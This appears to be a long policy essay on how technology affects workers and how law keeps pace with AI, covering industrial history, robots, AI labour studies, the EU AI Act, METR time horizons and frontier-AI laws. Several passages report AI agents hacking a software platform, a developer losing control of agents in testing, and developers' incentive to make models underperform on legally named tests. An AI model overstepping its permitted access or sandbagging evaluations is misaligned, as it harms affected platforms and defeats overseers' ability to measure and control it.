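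Some workers did far worse than the average. Machines cut the labour needed to spin 100 pounds of cotton from over 50,000 hours in the early 1700s to about 300 in 1795. Weavers gained at first, because cheap yarn created a boom in weaving, which people still did by hand at home. Then power looms spread, and the real wages of handloom weavers more than halved between 1806 and 1820. The economist David Ricardo told Parliament in 1819 that machinery did not reduce the demand for labour, but two years later he added a chapter to his main book saying he had changed his mind.

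Acemoglu and Johnson argue that workers share in the gains only when technology creates new tasks that make them more valuable and they have enough power to claim part of the result. They think both conditions were missing in the early nineteenth century. New tasks became important with the railways from the 1830s and widespread only after about 1850. Fewer than 10% of men could vote before 1832, and the law prevented workers from bargaining collectively. Their book *Power and Progress* (2023) attributes the later improvement to political reform and unions as well as to new kinds of work.

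*Power and Progress*, Markus' Academy's summary of a lecture by Acemoglu, makes a similar argument about American carmaking. It describes how electrified factories created new tasks while strong unions won workers a share of the proceeds, until both task creation and the unions weakened in the 1980s. But because the two rose and fell together, we can't tell from the car industry how much each contributed to workers' gains.

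Allen explains the British record with almost no reference to law or unions. In his model, the inventions that spread after 1800 raised the demand for capital, including factories, machines and houses for the people who moved to work in the factories. Capital and labour were poor substitutes, so if labour became 10% more expensive relative to capital, employers raised the ratio of capital to labour by only about 2%. Capital was therefore scarce, and the rate of profit rose from about 10% to over 20%. Workers saved almost nothing on average, but capitalists saved about a fifth of their profits, so higher profits paid for more investment. By mid-century the stock of capital had caught up with the new technology, and wages began to rise with productivity.

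The model reproduces the timing of the turn in wages fairly well, though a good fit doesn't prove that reform was unnecessary. Population growth also plays a large role, since the long lag in wages disappears when Allen simulates the period without it. The eventual rise in wages depends on new capital needing workers. If AI systems can run a factory alone, building more factories won't raise wages as it did in Victorian Britain.

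### What the dates of reform can show

Parliament repealed its general ban on workers' combinations in 1824 but gave unions secure legal status only in 1871. In Allen's figures, real wages were flat from 1800 to 1830 and grew by 0.86% a year from 1830 to 1860. Full legalisation therefore can't have started the rise.

The Factory Acts fit the turning point better. The Act of 1833 limited children's hours in textile mills and provided for inspectors to enforce the limits, and the Act of 1847 gave women and teenagers in the mills a ten-hour day. These laws probably made many lives better, but they restricted hours rather than setting pay, and they covered only a small part of the workforce. They may have raised some adults' wages by making labour scarcer, but they seem unlikely to have raised wages across the country.

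Reform more plausibly raised wages between 1860 and 1900, when they grew by 1.61% a year and output per worker grew by only 1.03%. Many working men got the vote in 1867 and 1884, and unions grew. However, cheap American grain arrived in the same decades, and only about one worker in ten belonged to a union in the early 1890s. Higher wages could also have helped unions grow, since better-paid workers can more easily afford dues.

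Until 1875, British employers could have workers prosecuted, and even jailed, for leaving a job in breach of contract. Suresh Naidu and Noam Yuchtman found in *Coercive Contract Enforcement* (2013) that after Parliament abolished these penalties, wages rose more in counties where there had been more prosecutions. Because this compares counties rather than just wages before and after the change, it is fairly good evidence that the new law moved money from employers to workers. But the economy was growing at the time, and other employers were keen to hire.

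There is also a dispute about whether labour as a whole lost ground. Crafts (2020), in *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution*, recalculates Allen's 46% rise in output per worker as 39%, and notes that Allen's own wage series rose by 18% rather than 12%. More importantly, he separates what wages cost employers from what they bought for workers. The price of British goods such as cotton cloth fell relative to the things workers' families bought, so wages rose more when measured against the goods employers sold than against the goods workers bought. Crafts estimates that labour's share of national income rose slightly, from about 56% in 1800 to 60% in 1860. Profits grew at the expense of landowners' rents. He concludes that the Industrial Revolution is not an example of technology sharply cutting labour's share.

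Crafts's correction weakens the usual story that capitalists took all the gains, and it makes Britain a poorer precedent for what people fear from AI. But a stable share for labour as a whole is compatible with the ruin of one trade, as happened to the handloom weavers. The choice of wage series also matters a great deal, since two other recent estimates put the rise in real wages between 1780 and 1840 at 35% and 46.5%. The British evidence supports a modest role for law. Law seems to have increased workers' share in some places once employers wanted more labour, but there is little sign that it created that demand.

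### Robots in America and Germany

Industrial robots provide a more recent test, with much better data. *Robots and Jobs* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2020) and *The Adjustment of Labor Markets to Robots* (Dauth, Findeisen and colleagues, 2021) used nearly the same method in two countries with different labour laws.

Both studies rely on the fact that carmakers install many robots and most other industries install few. A town where many people make cars is therefore more exposed to robots than one where they process food. Firms might install more robots where the local economy is booming, which would confuse cause and effect, so the researchers based their estimates on how fast the same industries adopted robots in other countries. *Robots and Jobs in the US Labor Market*, a summary from the research organisation NBER, describes the American study, which covers 19 industries.

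| | United States | Germany |
|---|---|---|
| Areas compared | 722 | 402 |
| Period | 1990–2007 | 1994–2014 |
| Change in local jobs per extra robot | About 6 fewer | 0.3 more, statistically indistinguishable from zero |
| Change in local wages per extra robot per 1,000 workers | About 0.8% lower | 0.04% lower, statistically indistinguishable from zero |

The American local figures come from MIT Sloan. MIT News reports a smaller national loss, about 3.3 workers per robot, because cheaper goods from one area benefit the others. The German estimate is imprecise, but Dauth and colleagues give two margins of error, and even the wider one rules out a loss of six jobs per robot.

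German factories lost about 1.7 jobs for each robot, but services gained roughly as many. Workers already employed in robot-using industries became more likely to stay at their original plant, often in a better job. Factories adjusted mainly by hiring fewer young people, who started their careers in services instead and were also more likely to go to university. Workers who had to leave their plant lost a lot of income. *Adjusting to Robots*, an earlier version of the study that Dauth and colleagues presented in 2018, reported that productivity rose while wages and labour's share of income fell, so workers who kept their jobs didn't necessarily share in the gain.

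Labour institutions probably explain some of the difference. Job losses in German manufacturing were concentrated in areas with weaker unions. In *Organized Labor Versus Robots?*, Findeisen, Dauth and Schlenker (2025) studied works councils in individual plants. These are elected bodies of employees that can block a dismissal unless a labour court overrules them. When a plant adopted robots for the first time, a works council raised the retention rate of production workers by about 4 percentage points. It also kept the wages of the most vulnerable workers about 3.5% higher than they would otherwise have been.

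These plants still bought robots, but better ones. They also trained more of their staff, and their productivity grew faster afterwards. This may be because a firm that faces costly dismissals won't buy a machine that replaces workers but barely improves output. The protection made little difference where workers were hard to replace, since managers there wanted to keep them anyway.

The researchers compared similar workers, but plants with works councils are usually large, and the councils were not randomly assigned. Another problem, raised by Acemoglu et al. (2025), is that firms with robots may grow at the expense of rivals. A council that saves jobs in one factory does not help workers at rival firms that lose customers to that factory.

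Institutions explain much less of the growth in German services. Most of this growth was in services to other businesses, and it came mainly from areas exposed to robots in car production. Germany exports many cars, so cheaper production may have increased foreign orders and given local suppliers more work. An American town making goods for a shrinking market would not get the same benefit from a works council.

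Stronger unions can even coincide with larger losses for some workers. *Robots and Unions* (2022) found that in 28 rich democracies exposed to robots, industrial employment of young and less-educated people fell more where unions were stronger. Using American data, Huetsch (2024) suggests that unions make layoffs costly, so firms cut hiring instead, which shifts the burden from older workers to younger ones. This fits the German results well, and it means that labour law partly determines which workers lose from automation, as well as how much owners and workers each get.

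### Early evidence from AI

The first signs of trouble from AI also concern young people. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford analysed records from ADP, the largest American payroll company. They found that employment of people aged 22 to 25 had fallen in the jobs most exposed to AI, such as programming and customer service, while employment of older workers in the same jobs had held steady. In their update of August 2026, the young workers' employment was 19% below that of their peers. The update, whose title begins *No Widespread Displacement*, does not claim that AI has reduced employment overall.

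Other explanations are possible. Technology firms had hired too many people during the pandemic, and interest rates rose sharply in 2022, the year ChatGPT came out. The Stanford researchers compared jobs within the same firm, which rules out a firm-wide hiring freeze as the cause but not a decision to cut back on programmers in particular. The Budget Lab at Yale found in *Evaluating the Impact of AI on the Labor Market* (2025) that the mix of occupations was changing only slightly faster than in earlier periods of new technology, and that the change had begun before ChatGPT.

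Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard, in *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers to their pay records. Chatbot users saved about 3% of their working time, but the study found no significant effect on their earnings or hours. Only 3% to 7% of the gain reached workers' pay. For someone who earns $50,000, a 3% saving is worth $1,500 a year, of which 5%, or $75, would reach their pay. The survey ended before AI agents became widely useful, so it is weak evidence about employment in 2026, but it shows how little of a gain may reach pay when nobody bargains over it.

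Hollywood's writers and actors bargained over AI through long strikes in 2023. Under the writers' contract, text from an AI system could not count as a writer's work or as source material. Without this rule, a studio could have generated a poor first draft and paid a writer the lower rate for rewriting it. Studios could not make writers use AI, and had to disclose any AI-generated material they gave them. The actors won the right to consent to digital copies of themselves and to be paid when studios used those copies. A studio that used a copy in place of an actor it had employed generally had to pay that actor for the days the work would have taken.

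These terms are clever because they remove much of the saving from replacing someone while still allowing useful tools. But they worked because studios needed the strikers. Viewers wanted particular actors, and nearly all experienced screenwriters belonged to one union. Call-centre workers have neither advantage. The contracts also could not stop a new company without union staff from making films largely with AI, or require a studio to commission as many scripts as before.

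Laws can protect workers who have no union. In 2026 California banned firing decisions made by AI alone, after Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a broader bill in 2025. Such a rule helps a delivery driver whom an app would otherwise dismiss because of a faulty location signal, because a person has to review the case. It doesn't help drivers whose employer has bought self-driving vans, because the rule still lets a manager dismiss them. It may not help the first driver either if one manager approves hundreds of dismissals in an afternoon.

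### If labour loses most of its value

Ricardo wrote in an 1821 letter that there would be no demand for labour if machinery could do all the work. Nothing close to this has happened, but measures for sharing the gains from AI differ greatly in how well they would work if it did.

| Measure | What it depends on | If labour loses most of its market value |
|---|---|---|
| Unions, works councils, contracts | Employers needing workers | Little bargaining power once old contracts expire |
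| Dismissal rules | Jobs that still exist | Delay losses for people already employed |
| Benefits paid for by taxes on wages | A large total wage bill | Run short of money |
| Competition law | Rival producers | Still lowers prices, but only helps people with an income |
| Taxes on capital or computing | Governments being able to find and tax them | Still work |
| Public ownership stakes | Secure shares in profitable firms | Still work |
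| Income guarantees | Some other source of revenue | Still work if capital pays for them |

Korinek and Stiglitz conclude that policy should move from steering technology towards redistribution as labour loses value, which fits the lower half of the table. Funding that redistribution would be difficult because governments now depend heavily on taxing wages. Individual income and payroll taxes supply about 84% of American federal revenue, and most of that comes from work. Corporate income tax supplies about 11%.

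A guaranteed income of $12,000 a year for each of roughly 267 million American adults would cost $3.2 trillion. In an economy of $30 trillion where owners of capital receive 40% of income, they would have to pay about 27% of it to cover the cost. If their share rose to 80%, the rate would be about 13%. The guarantee therefore gets easier to afford as labour loses value, provided that the government can tax capital. (It would also have to replace the money it now gets from taxing wages for everything else.)

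The usual objection to a guaranteed income is that people will work less. In *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (2024), Eva Vivalt and colleagues studied 1,000 Americans on low incomes who received $1,000 a month for three years. They worked about 1.3 hours a week less than a comparison group. That reduction matters while the economy needs their labour, but it would matter much less if machines could do the same work for less money.

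Capital is harder to tax than wages because its owners can move it. Computing is attractive to tax because data centres are hard to hide, but a company can build the next one abroad. A tax on each unit of computing would also bring in less revenue as developers learned to do more with fewer chips. A tax on AI services sold to domestic customers would be harder to avoid, because the company can't move its customers, but it would raise prices for hospitals and schools.

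Public ownership gives people a claim on profits without taxing each sale. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, proposed in *Moore's Law for Everything* (2021) that large American companies should pay 2.5% of their value each year in shares, to a fund that would make payments to every adult. A company worth $1 trillion would hand over $25 billion in the first year, or about $94 per adult, so large payments would require many companies or many years. If the fund kept the shares, it would own about 22% of each company after ten years. Other governments can't require this of American companies, but they can buy shares, as Norway's oil fund does. The main drawback is that a government that profits from an AI company may be slower to restrict it.

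Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend since 1982 from a fund built on oil revenue, which shows that such a scheme can last. But the governor cut the payment roughly in half in 2016, when the state was short of money, and residents could not strike to restore it. The handloom weavers had neither the vote nor the right to bargain. People living on the profits of AI would have only the vote, and their income would depend on how much influence their votes still had.

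## Whether rules can keep pace with AI

A tax on computing or a public stake in AI companies helps only if a legislature passes it in time. Many people doubt that legislatures can, since AI changes within months and statutes take years. The European Union's experience supports their view of how long legislation takes. The harm from a delay is harder to judge, because it depends on which rule is late.

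### Collingridge's dilemma

The classic account of why timing is difficult is Collingridge's dilemma. *Silicon Sovereigns* (Chesterman, 2025) summarises it as the problem that a technology is easy to control before its harms are known but hard to control afterwards. One example in Collingridge's *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) is a British royal commission in the early years of the motor car, which thought the most serious problem was the dust that cars threw up from untarred roads.

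Governments have restricted some technologies too much and others too little. *Architecture Without an Architect?* (Chesterman, 2026) argues that the United States fell behind in stem-cell research after Christian lobbyists secured a moratorium in 2001 (strictly, a limit on federal funding). Governments did little about social media for two decades and are still struggling with its harms.

Suppose a safety rule costs society 10 units and prevents 50 units of harm if the harm is real. A government that waits two years will find out whether it is real and can adopt the rule only if it is, but by then the technology is entrenched and the rule prevents only 20 units. If the chance that the harm is real is 15%, acting now loses 2.5 units on average, while waiting gains 1.5. If the chance is 40%, acting now gains 10 and waiting gains 4. The two choices are equally good at 25%.

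The government could also use a reporting law to learn sooner. Suppose the law costs 1 and reveals the truth after one year, when the rule would still prevent 35 in harm. At a 15% chance of harm, the reporting law is worth 2.75, more than either acting now or waiting. With these invented numbers, reporting is best when the chance of harm is between about 7% and 36%.

This is roughly the reasoning behind SB 53, California's 2025 law on frontier AI. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, calls the choice between acting too early and too late an "evidence dilemma", which SB 53 is supposed to ease by producing evidence for later laws. That benefit disappears if companies don't have to report the events that matter.

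### Five years for the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act is the most ambitious attempt so far to regulate AI by statute, and its timetable is a good measure of how long that takes.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| April 2021 | The European Commission proposes the Act, without specific duties for general-purpose models |
| November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT |
| December 2023 | Negotiators agree on the main text, including duties for general-purpose models |
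| August 2024 | The Act enters into force |
| February 2025 | Bans on a few uses begin |
| August 2025 | Duties for developers of general-purpose models begin |
| August 2026 | The Commission gains power to fine those developers |
| December 2027 | Duties begin for high-risk uses such as hiring and credit (originally August 2026) |
| August 2028 | Duties begin for AI in regulated products such as medical devices (originally August 2027) |

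ChatGPT was released while legislators were still debating a proposal that did not specifically address systems like it. They then took about a year to add a set of duties for general-purpose models. So legislators can react fairly quickly once a technology has been released, at least if they are already working on a bill.

Negotiators took about 32 months to agree on the EU's AI Act, and another 32 passed before the Commission could fine developers of general-purpose models. Faster negotiations could have shortened only the first period. Companies and regulators used the second to work out what the duties meant in practice, and for high-risk uses they needed more time. The bodies writing the technical standards fell behind, and the Commission proposed a postponement. The amending law entered into force on 27 July 2026 (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026),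 six days before the original duties would have begun.

### What METR's doubling times measure

The postponement from August 2026 to December 2027 lasts 16 months. If the abilities of AI double every four months, they would double four times in that period, a 16-fold increase, though this figure needs careful interpretation.

METR, a Californian research organisation, gives AI agents tasks, mostly in software, and times skilled people doing the same tasks. For each model, it fits a curve relating success to task length and finds the length at which the model succeeds half the time, called the model's time horizon. The time horizon was 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. It doubled nearly eight times in 35 months, or once every four and a half months.

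The estimated rate depends on the period measured. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives a doubling time of 89 days since 2024 and about 196 days since 2019. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gives roughly four months.

| Doubling time | Doublings in 16 months | Growth in time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 196 days | 2.5 | About 6-fold |
| 4 months | 4 | 16-fold |
| 89 days | 5.5 | About 44-fold |

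METR later corrected its method, which cut recent values by up to 20%, only about a third of a doubling. A bigger problem is that METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, and an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had already reached at least 16 hours by spring 2026. METR therefore can't use those tasks to confirm a projection of the trend to December 2027.

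The measurements are good evidence that, when success is easy to check, AI agents can complete much longer software tasks than they could two years ago. They don't measure how dangerous the agents are. They also don't show that an agent can replace an engineer for 12 hours, since it fails half of tasks that long and real jobs are messier than the test tasks.

Danger matters most in judging the postponement, because the high-risk duties cover things like software that ranks job applicants, which can discriminate without being very capable. If employers use such software to screen 10 million applications a month, they will screen 160 million without the new protections during the 16-month delay, whether the time horizon grows 6-fold or 44-fold.

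Rapid progress matters more for the duties on general-purpose models, which Europe did not postpone. Negotiators settled them when the leading models had horizons of minutes, and enforcement began when those horizons had reached at least 16 hours. The duties have remained more useful than one might expect because the main ones are general. Developers of the riskiest models must assess and reduce serious risks, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents. A list of forbidden chatbot answers would have been much less useful for regulating agents.

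### Leaving it to the courts

If general wording ages well, that may support Dickinson's (2026) argument in *Law Proofing the Future* that legislators should rely on the most general laws they have. He thinks societies react to new technologies by marvelling, then panicking, then legislating, a pattern he traces from the printing press through elevators to ChatGPT. Fraud, negligence and breach of contract are wrong whatever machine someone uses, so courts can apply the existing rules case by case.

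He argues that legislators have to guess where a technology is going, while a judge considers events that have already happened. He also expects large technology companies to shape any statute written for them, because they care about it much more than the average voter does. And once an agency has made a rule, the procedures for changing it are so burdensome that the agency tends to leave it alone.

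Chesterman's case study is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which Congress passed in the 1980s to deal with hacking. He notes that, read literally, the Act made sharing a password with a spouse punishable by jail. But the example also counts against relying on courts, because the Supreme Court did not settle on a narrower reading until 2021.

California is now testing Dickinson's approach. On 16 November 2026 it sued OpenAI over the July attack on Hugging Face. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on the state's Unfair Competition Law and on public nuisance, which has been in California's Civil Code since 1872. Neither was written for AI. The state filed within four months of the attack, much faster than legislatures usually pass new statutes.

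The case also shows that a lawsuit may have little immediate effect. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports that the state wants $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. OpenAI told the attorney general that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. If each of those counts as one violation, the penalty would be around $200,000 per defendant, which is very little for a company of OpenAI's size. If the court instead counts each user whom OpenAI misled about safety as a violation, a million such users would bring the penalty to $2.5 billion per defendant.

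A court order changing how OpenAI tests its models could matter more than any money the company has to pay. In *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform*, Myrow (2026) interviews the Stanford law professor Daniel Ho, who thinks a judge might require better monitoring. Ho also expects the evidence exchanged before trial to give a fuller account of what happened, though Myrow points out that a settlement could prevent this. OpenAI denies stonewalling the state, and the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) quotes the company as complaining that the suit singles it out over a problem every major laboratory has identified.

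Judges are less suited to setting policy for a whole industry. LAist's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026) reports that, four days before California sued, a coalition of online safety and consumer groups asked a court to stop five leading AI companies from developing their technology further. To grant the request, a judge would have to do the guesswork that Dickinson wants to spare legislators, weighing the benefits of future medicines against the risk of future disasters when the companies hold most of the evidence.

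### Making developers pay

Liability, the legal duty to pay for harm one has caused, can reduce guesswork by regulators because they don't have to know which precautions work. Suppose a $5 million safeguard would cut the yearly chance of a $1 billion accident from 2% to 1%. A developer that has to pay for the accident saves an average of $10 million a year in damages, so it buys the safeguard. If a better one appears next year, the developer has a reason to adopt it without any change in the law.

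But a company can't pay more than it has. If the developer in the example is worth $200 million, the safeguard saves it only $2 million a year, so it will do without the safeguard. The economist Steven Shavell analysed this problem in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). The problem gets worse as the possible harm grows, so liability is weakest against catastrophes. Compulsory insurance helps up to the amount that insurers will cover, which is far below the cost of, say, an engineered pandemic.

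The legal scholar Gabriel Weil proposes a partial remedy in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Courts would add punitive damages in smaller cases to reflect the disaster that might have happened. If ten such cases occur for every catastrophe costing $100 billion, the developer would pay an extra $10 billion in each. This would give developers about the right incentive, but a jury would have to estimate the odds of an event that has never occurred, and even the richest developers would struggle to pay such damages more than a few times.

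Victims also have to prove what caused their loss. In an ordinary negligence case they must show that the developer took too little care, and the field has few settled standards for judging that. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive removes the need to prove carelessness when a product, including software, is defective. Member states had until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law. Victims must still prove the defect and its link to their injury, although courts can presume them in some very technical cases.

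American legislators have been more cautious. In 2024, Governor Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047, which would have let the attorney general sue over serious harm from frontier models. California passed SB 53 a year later, after lobbying by the technology industry. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, reports that legislators gave up liability provisions to pass it. This supports Dickinson's warning about industry influence, though here companies used their influence to weaken a law rather than to burden smaller rivals.

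### Rules that switch on by themselves

A legislature could also pass strict rules now that take effect only if AI becomes dangerous enough. Skladany's *Adaptive AI Laws* proposes statutes that work like decision trees. One branch would raise benefits and tax the rich if jobs disappear, while another would improve sick leave and reduce corporate subsidies if employment grows. Other rules would tighten gradually as models become more capable, and developers would know what to expect.

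Several laboratories have promised to adopt particular safeguards once a model has a particular ability. Skladany objects that these promises don't bind every laboratory, carry no penalty and leave a public decision to private companies. They are also easy to change. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development without adequate safeguards, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

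An automatic rule needs a trigger that officials can measure, and finding one is the hard part for AI. SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, while the EU presumes serious risk above 10²⁵. The advantage of this measure is that developers can count operations before they finish training, but a fixed threshold becomes a worse guide to a model's performance as training methods improve. If better methods cut the computing needed for a given performance to a third each year, a model that takes 3 × 10²⁶ operations today would take 10²⁶ next year and about 3 × 10²⁵ the year after, though its developer and users may be no safer. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the definitions each year from 2027, but only the legislature can adopt them.

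A trigger based on ability would be closer to what legislators care about. But if a law written in 2025 had imposed new duties at a time horizon of 40 hours, officials would now depend on a measurement that METR can't reliably make. Developers would also have a reason to make their models do badly on the test named in the law.

American unemployment insurance has a working trigger. In many states, people can claim benefits for longer when the unemployment rate passes a set level. The rate comes from a public agency with no stake in the result, and the people who benefit from the trigger are voters.

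Triggers that hurt organised groups have a worse record. In 1997 Congress adopted a formula that automatically cut what Medicare paid doctors if spending grew too fast. Doctors objected, and from 2003 Congress overrode the cuts 17 times before repealing the formula in 2015. The EU's postponement was somewhat similar, in that everybody had known about the automatic start date of August 2026 for two years, and legislators moved it in the final week. They had a good reason, since the standards weren't ready, but legislators will usually have a good reason to postpone. Skladany considers it an advantage that legislators can always amend an adaptive law, but this may also make developers doubt that its strictest provisions will ever take effect.

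### Paying someone else to check

Governments have trouble hiring people who understand frontier AI, so some proposals hand the checking to private firms. Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, set out one version in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). The government sets a target outcome, such as a maximum rate of dangerous failures, and licenses private regulators to achieve it. Developers must hire one of them. These regulators can change their methods as fast as the technology changes, and the government revokes the licence of any that miss the target.

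California has considered two bills along these lines. The original 2025 version of SB 813 proposed that private bodies certify AI developers under the attorney general's supervision and that certified developers get some protection against lawsuits. AB 1405, from the same year, proposed a public register of AI auditors and restrictions on auditors taking jobs with companies they had audited. SB 1119, which Newsom signed in September 2026, requires independent audits for a narrower purpose, the safety of children who use companion chatbots, according to Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation*.

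Auditors may try to please the companies that pay them. Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $52 million in 2000, more than half of it for work other than auditing, and collapsed the next year. SB 813 as originally written would have made this problem worse, because a certificate from a lenient auditor would also have shielded the developer in court.

The evidence on how to fix this problem is unusually good. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013) reports an experiment by Esther Duflo and colleagues with several hundred factories in Gujarat, India, that were legally required to hire private firms to measure their pollution. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a common fund and sent other inspectors to repeat some of the measurements. Those auditors were about 80% less likely to pass a factory that was over the limit, and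 the factories then polluted less.

An AI audit scheme could copy the random assignment and the common fund. Repeating the measurements would be harder than it is for chimney smoke, which anyone with the right instrument can measure. Two competent teams can disagree about whether a model is safe, and both need access that only the developer can give.

Qualified auditors are also scarce. One contributor to the Carnegie report on SB 53 has since moved to Anthropic, another to OpenAI, and a third to the California Office of Emergency Services, which receives incident reports under the law. These moves are not improper. In a field this small, a rule barring auditors from working for companies they have audited would have significant drawbacks. Ziosi concludes that California still has to strengthen its capacity for evaluating models.

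### The laws in December 2026

The American laws on frontier AI mostly require companies to disclose things. None of those below requires a government's permission to train a model.

| Measure | Who is covered | Main duties | Penalty | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations, with extra duties above $500 million in revenue | Publish a safety framework and a report on each new model, report serious incidents within 15 days | Up to $1 million per violation | January 2026 |
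| New York, RAISE Act | Developers of such models with revenue above $500 million | Publish a safety framework, report incidents within 72 hours | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for repeat violations | January 2027 |
| White House accord | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI | Internal controls, an outside auditor, a board committee | None | Signed September 2026 |
| EU AI Act, riskiest general-purpose models | Developers of models above 10²⁵ operations sold in the EU | Assess and reduce risks, report serious incidents | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 |

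The Californian thresholds appear in La Nación's *Artificial Intelligence Act*. Illinois has also enacted a law, SB 315. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups it with the California and New York laws as based on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

For a company with $40 billion in yearly revenue, the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation under SB 53 and $1.2 billion under the European rules. The Californian law may still influence such a company, because prosecutors, investors and journalists can hold it to its published safety framework. Part of California's case against OpenAI is that the company misled the public about its safeguards. A law that makes developers describe their safeguards therefore produces more statements that can be tested under the older rules against deception. Dickinson's choice between general and specific law does not account for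 this.

However, SB 53 failed its first big test because it did not cover the Hugging Face attack, as Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*. The law requires companies to report loss of control over a model only if someone dies or suffers bodily injury. Nobody was hurt in the attack, so California did not get a report. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, called this gap in the law a mistake.

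OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but after the attack it asked California to strengthen it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). It made the request on 24 August, a week before the legislative session ended. Chesterman argues that major changes in global institutions usually need a crisis, and observes that technology companies tend to accept regulation in theory while opposing each specific proposal. OpenAI's change of mind fits his point about crises and is a welcome exception to his point about companies.

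The White House accord took much less time than any statute, but nobody can enforce it, though Trump called it "morally binding", as NDTV Profit reported in *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026). A signatory could appoint a lenient auditor and break no law. Telling customers about controls it didn't have would be riskier, since that could lead to a deception case like California's.

### Whether Washington will override the states

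Three state laws with different deadlines are a nuisance for companies, and the industry wants Congress to replace them with one national standard. CCIA, an industry trade group, counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) adds that CCIA's estimate of $600 billion in federal savings from a national standard rests on the group's own assumptions.

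Congress has not agreed to block state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on them from a budget bill. Trump then tried other means, setting up a task force to sue states through an executive order in December 2025. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement under which federal rules would override some state laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) notes that neither measure is a statute, and the privacy group EPIC disputes that a president or an agency can override state law this way.

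Pressure from Washington has worked anyway in some places. A frontier AI bill in Utah, much like SB 53, passed a House committee without dissent but died in the state Senate after the White House wrote that it was "categorically opposed", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Colorado replaced its broad AI law with a weaker one before any court had ruled on the lawsuits against it. Connecticut's governor, however, signed an AI law despite the industry's objections.

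The leading bill in Congress is the FRONTIER Act, which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in July 2026. The original version would have barred states from imposing new duties on AI developers in risk transparency, auditing and incident reporting. Democrats won both houses in November, and *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Trahan is now rewriting the bill to override only weaker state laws. Obernolte hasn't agreed to the changes, and the bill would still need Trump's signature or enough votes to overcome his veto.

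A separate House draft would freeze state AI laws for three years. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) quotes the Utah bill's sponsor, Doug Fiefia, telling a panel that "three years is a lifetime in AI." At a doubling every four months, three years would be nine doublings, though nobody knows whether the trend will last that long. Even at half that pace, the freeze would be a bad idea if Congress then failed to update its own rules, because only state legislatures have regulated frontier developers in the US so far.

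Trahan's approach avoids this, but judges would sometimes find it hard to decide whether a state law was more protective than the federal one. If the federal deadline for reporting an incident were five days, New York's 72-hour deadline would survive and California's 15-day deadline would not. But a state might require reports within a day and cover only incidents in which somebody died, while the federal law allowed five days and covered every escape from a test environment. Developers could release several new models before a court decided which law was more protective.

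## What technical safeguards do and what law adds

Some forms of protection work without a legislature, a court or a police force. A lock stops burglars whether or not they know the law, and encryption hides a message from thieves in any country. If engineers can build enough protection into AI, and into whatever AI might attack, it matters much less that statutes take years to pass. This is probably the strongest argument against putting law and custom first.

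### Design as a form of regulation

In *Code and Other Laws of Cyberspace* (1999), the law professor Lawrence Lessig lists four things that regulate behaviour: law, norms, markets and "architecture", meaning the design of the physical world or of software. A driver may slow down to avoid a fine, to keep the neighbours' good opinion, to save petrol or to avoid damaging the car on a speed bump. Online, the architecture is code. A programmer who makes users register under their real names restricts anonymity at least as effectively as a statute could.

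Law usually punishes people after they act, whereas design can make an act difficult or impossible. A speed bump slows drivers even when no police officer is present, but it also slows ambulances, and nobody can appeal against it. Lessig worried that companies would regulate people through code without the public debate that a law gets.

Payment cards show how well design can work. Around 2015, American shops began switching in large numbers from magnetic stripes to chips, which are much harder for fraudsters to copy. Visa reported that by March 2019 counterfeit fraud had fallen 87% at shops that had upgraded. Laws against card fraud had existed for decades without achieving anything similar. But the card networks also sped up the switch with a rule that, from October 2015, charged the cost of counterfeit fraud to whichever party, the bank or the shop, hadn't upgraded.

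Governments can also regulate through design. Lessig uses the example of seat belts. A government could fine people who don't wear them, subsidise insurance for people who do, pay for a publicity campaign, or require cars that won't start until the driver buckles up. American regulators effectively required such cars for the 1974 model year. Drivers hated them, and Congress banned the requirement before the year ended, so regulating by design also needs political support.

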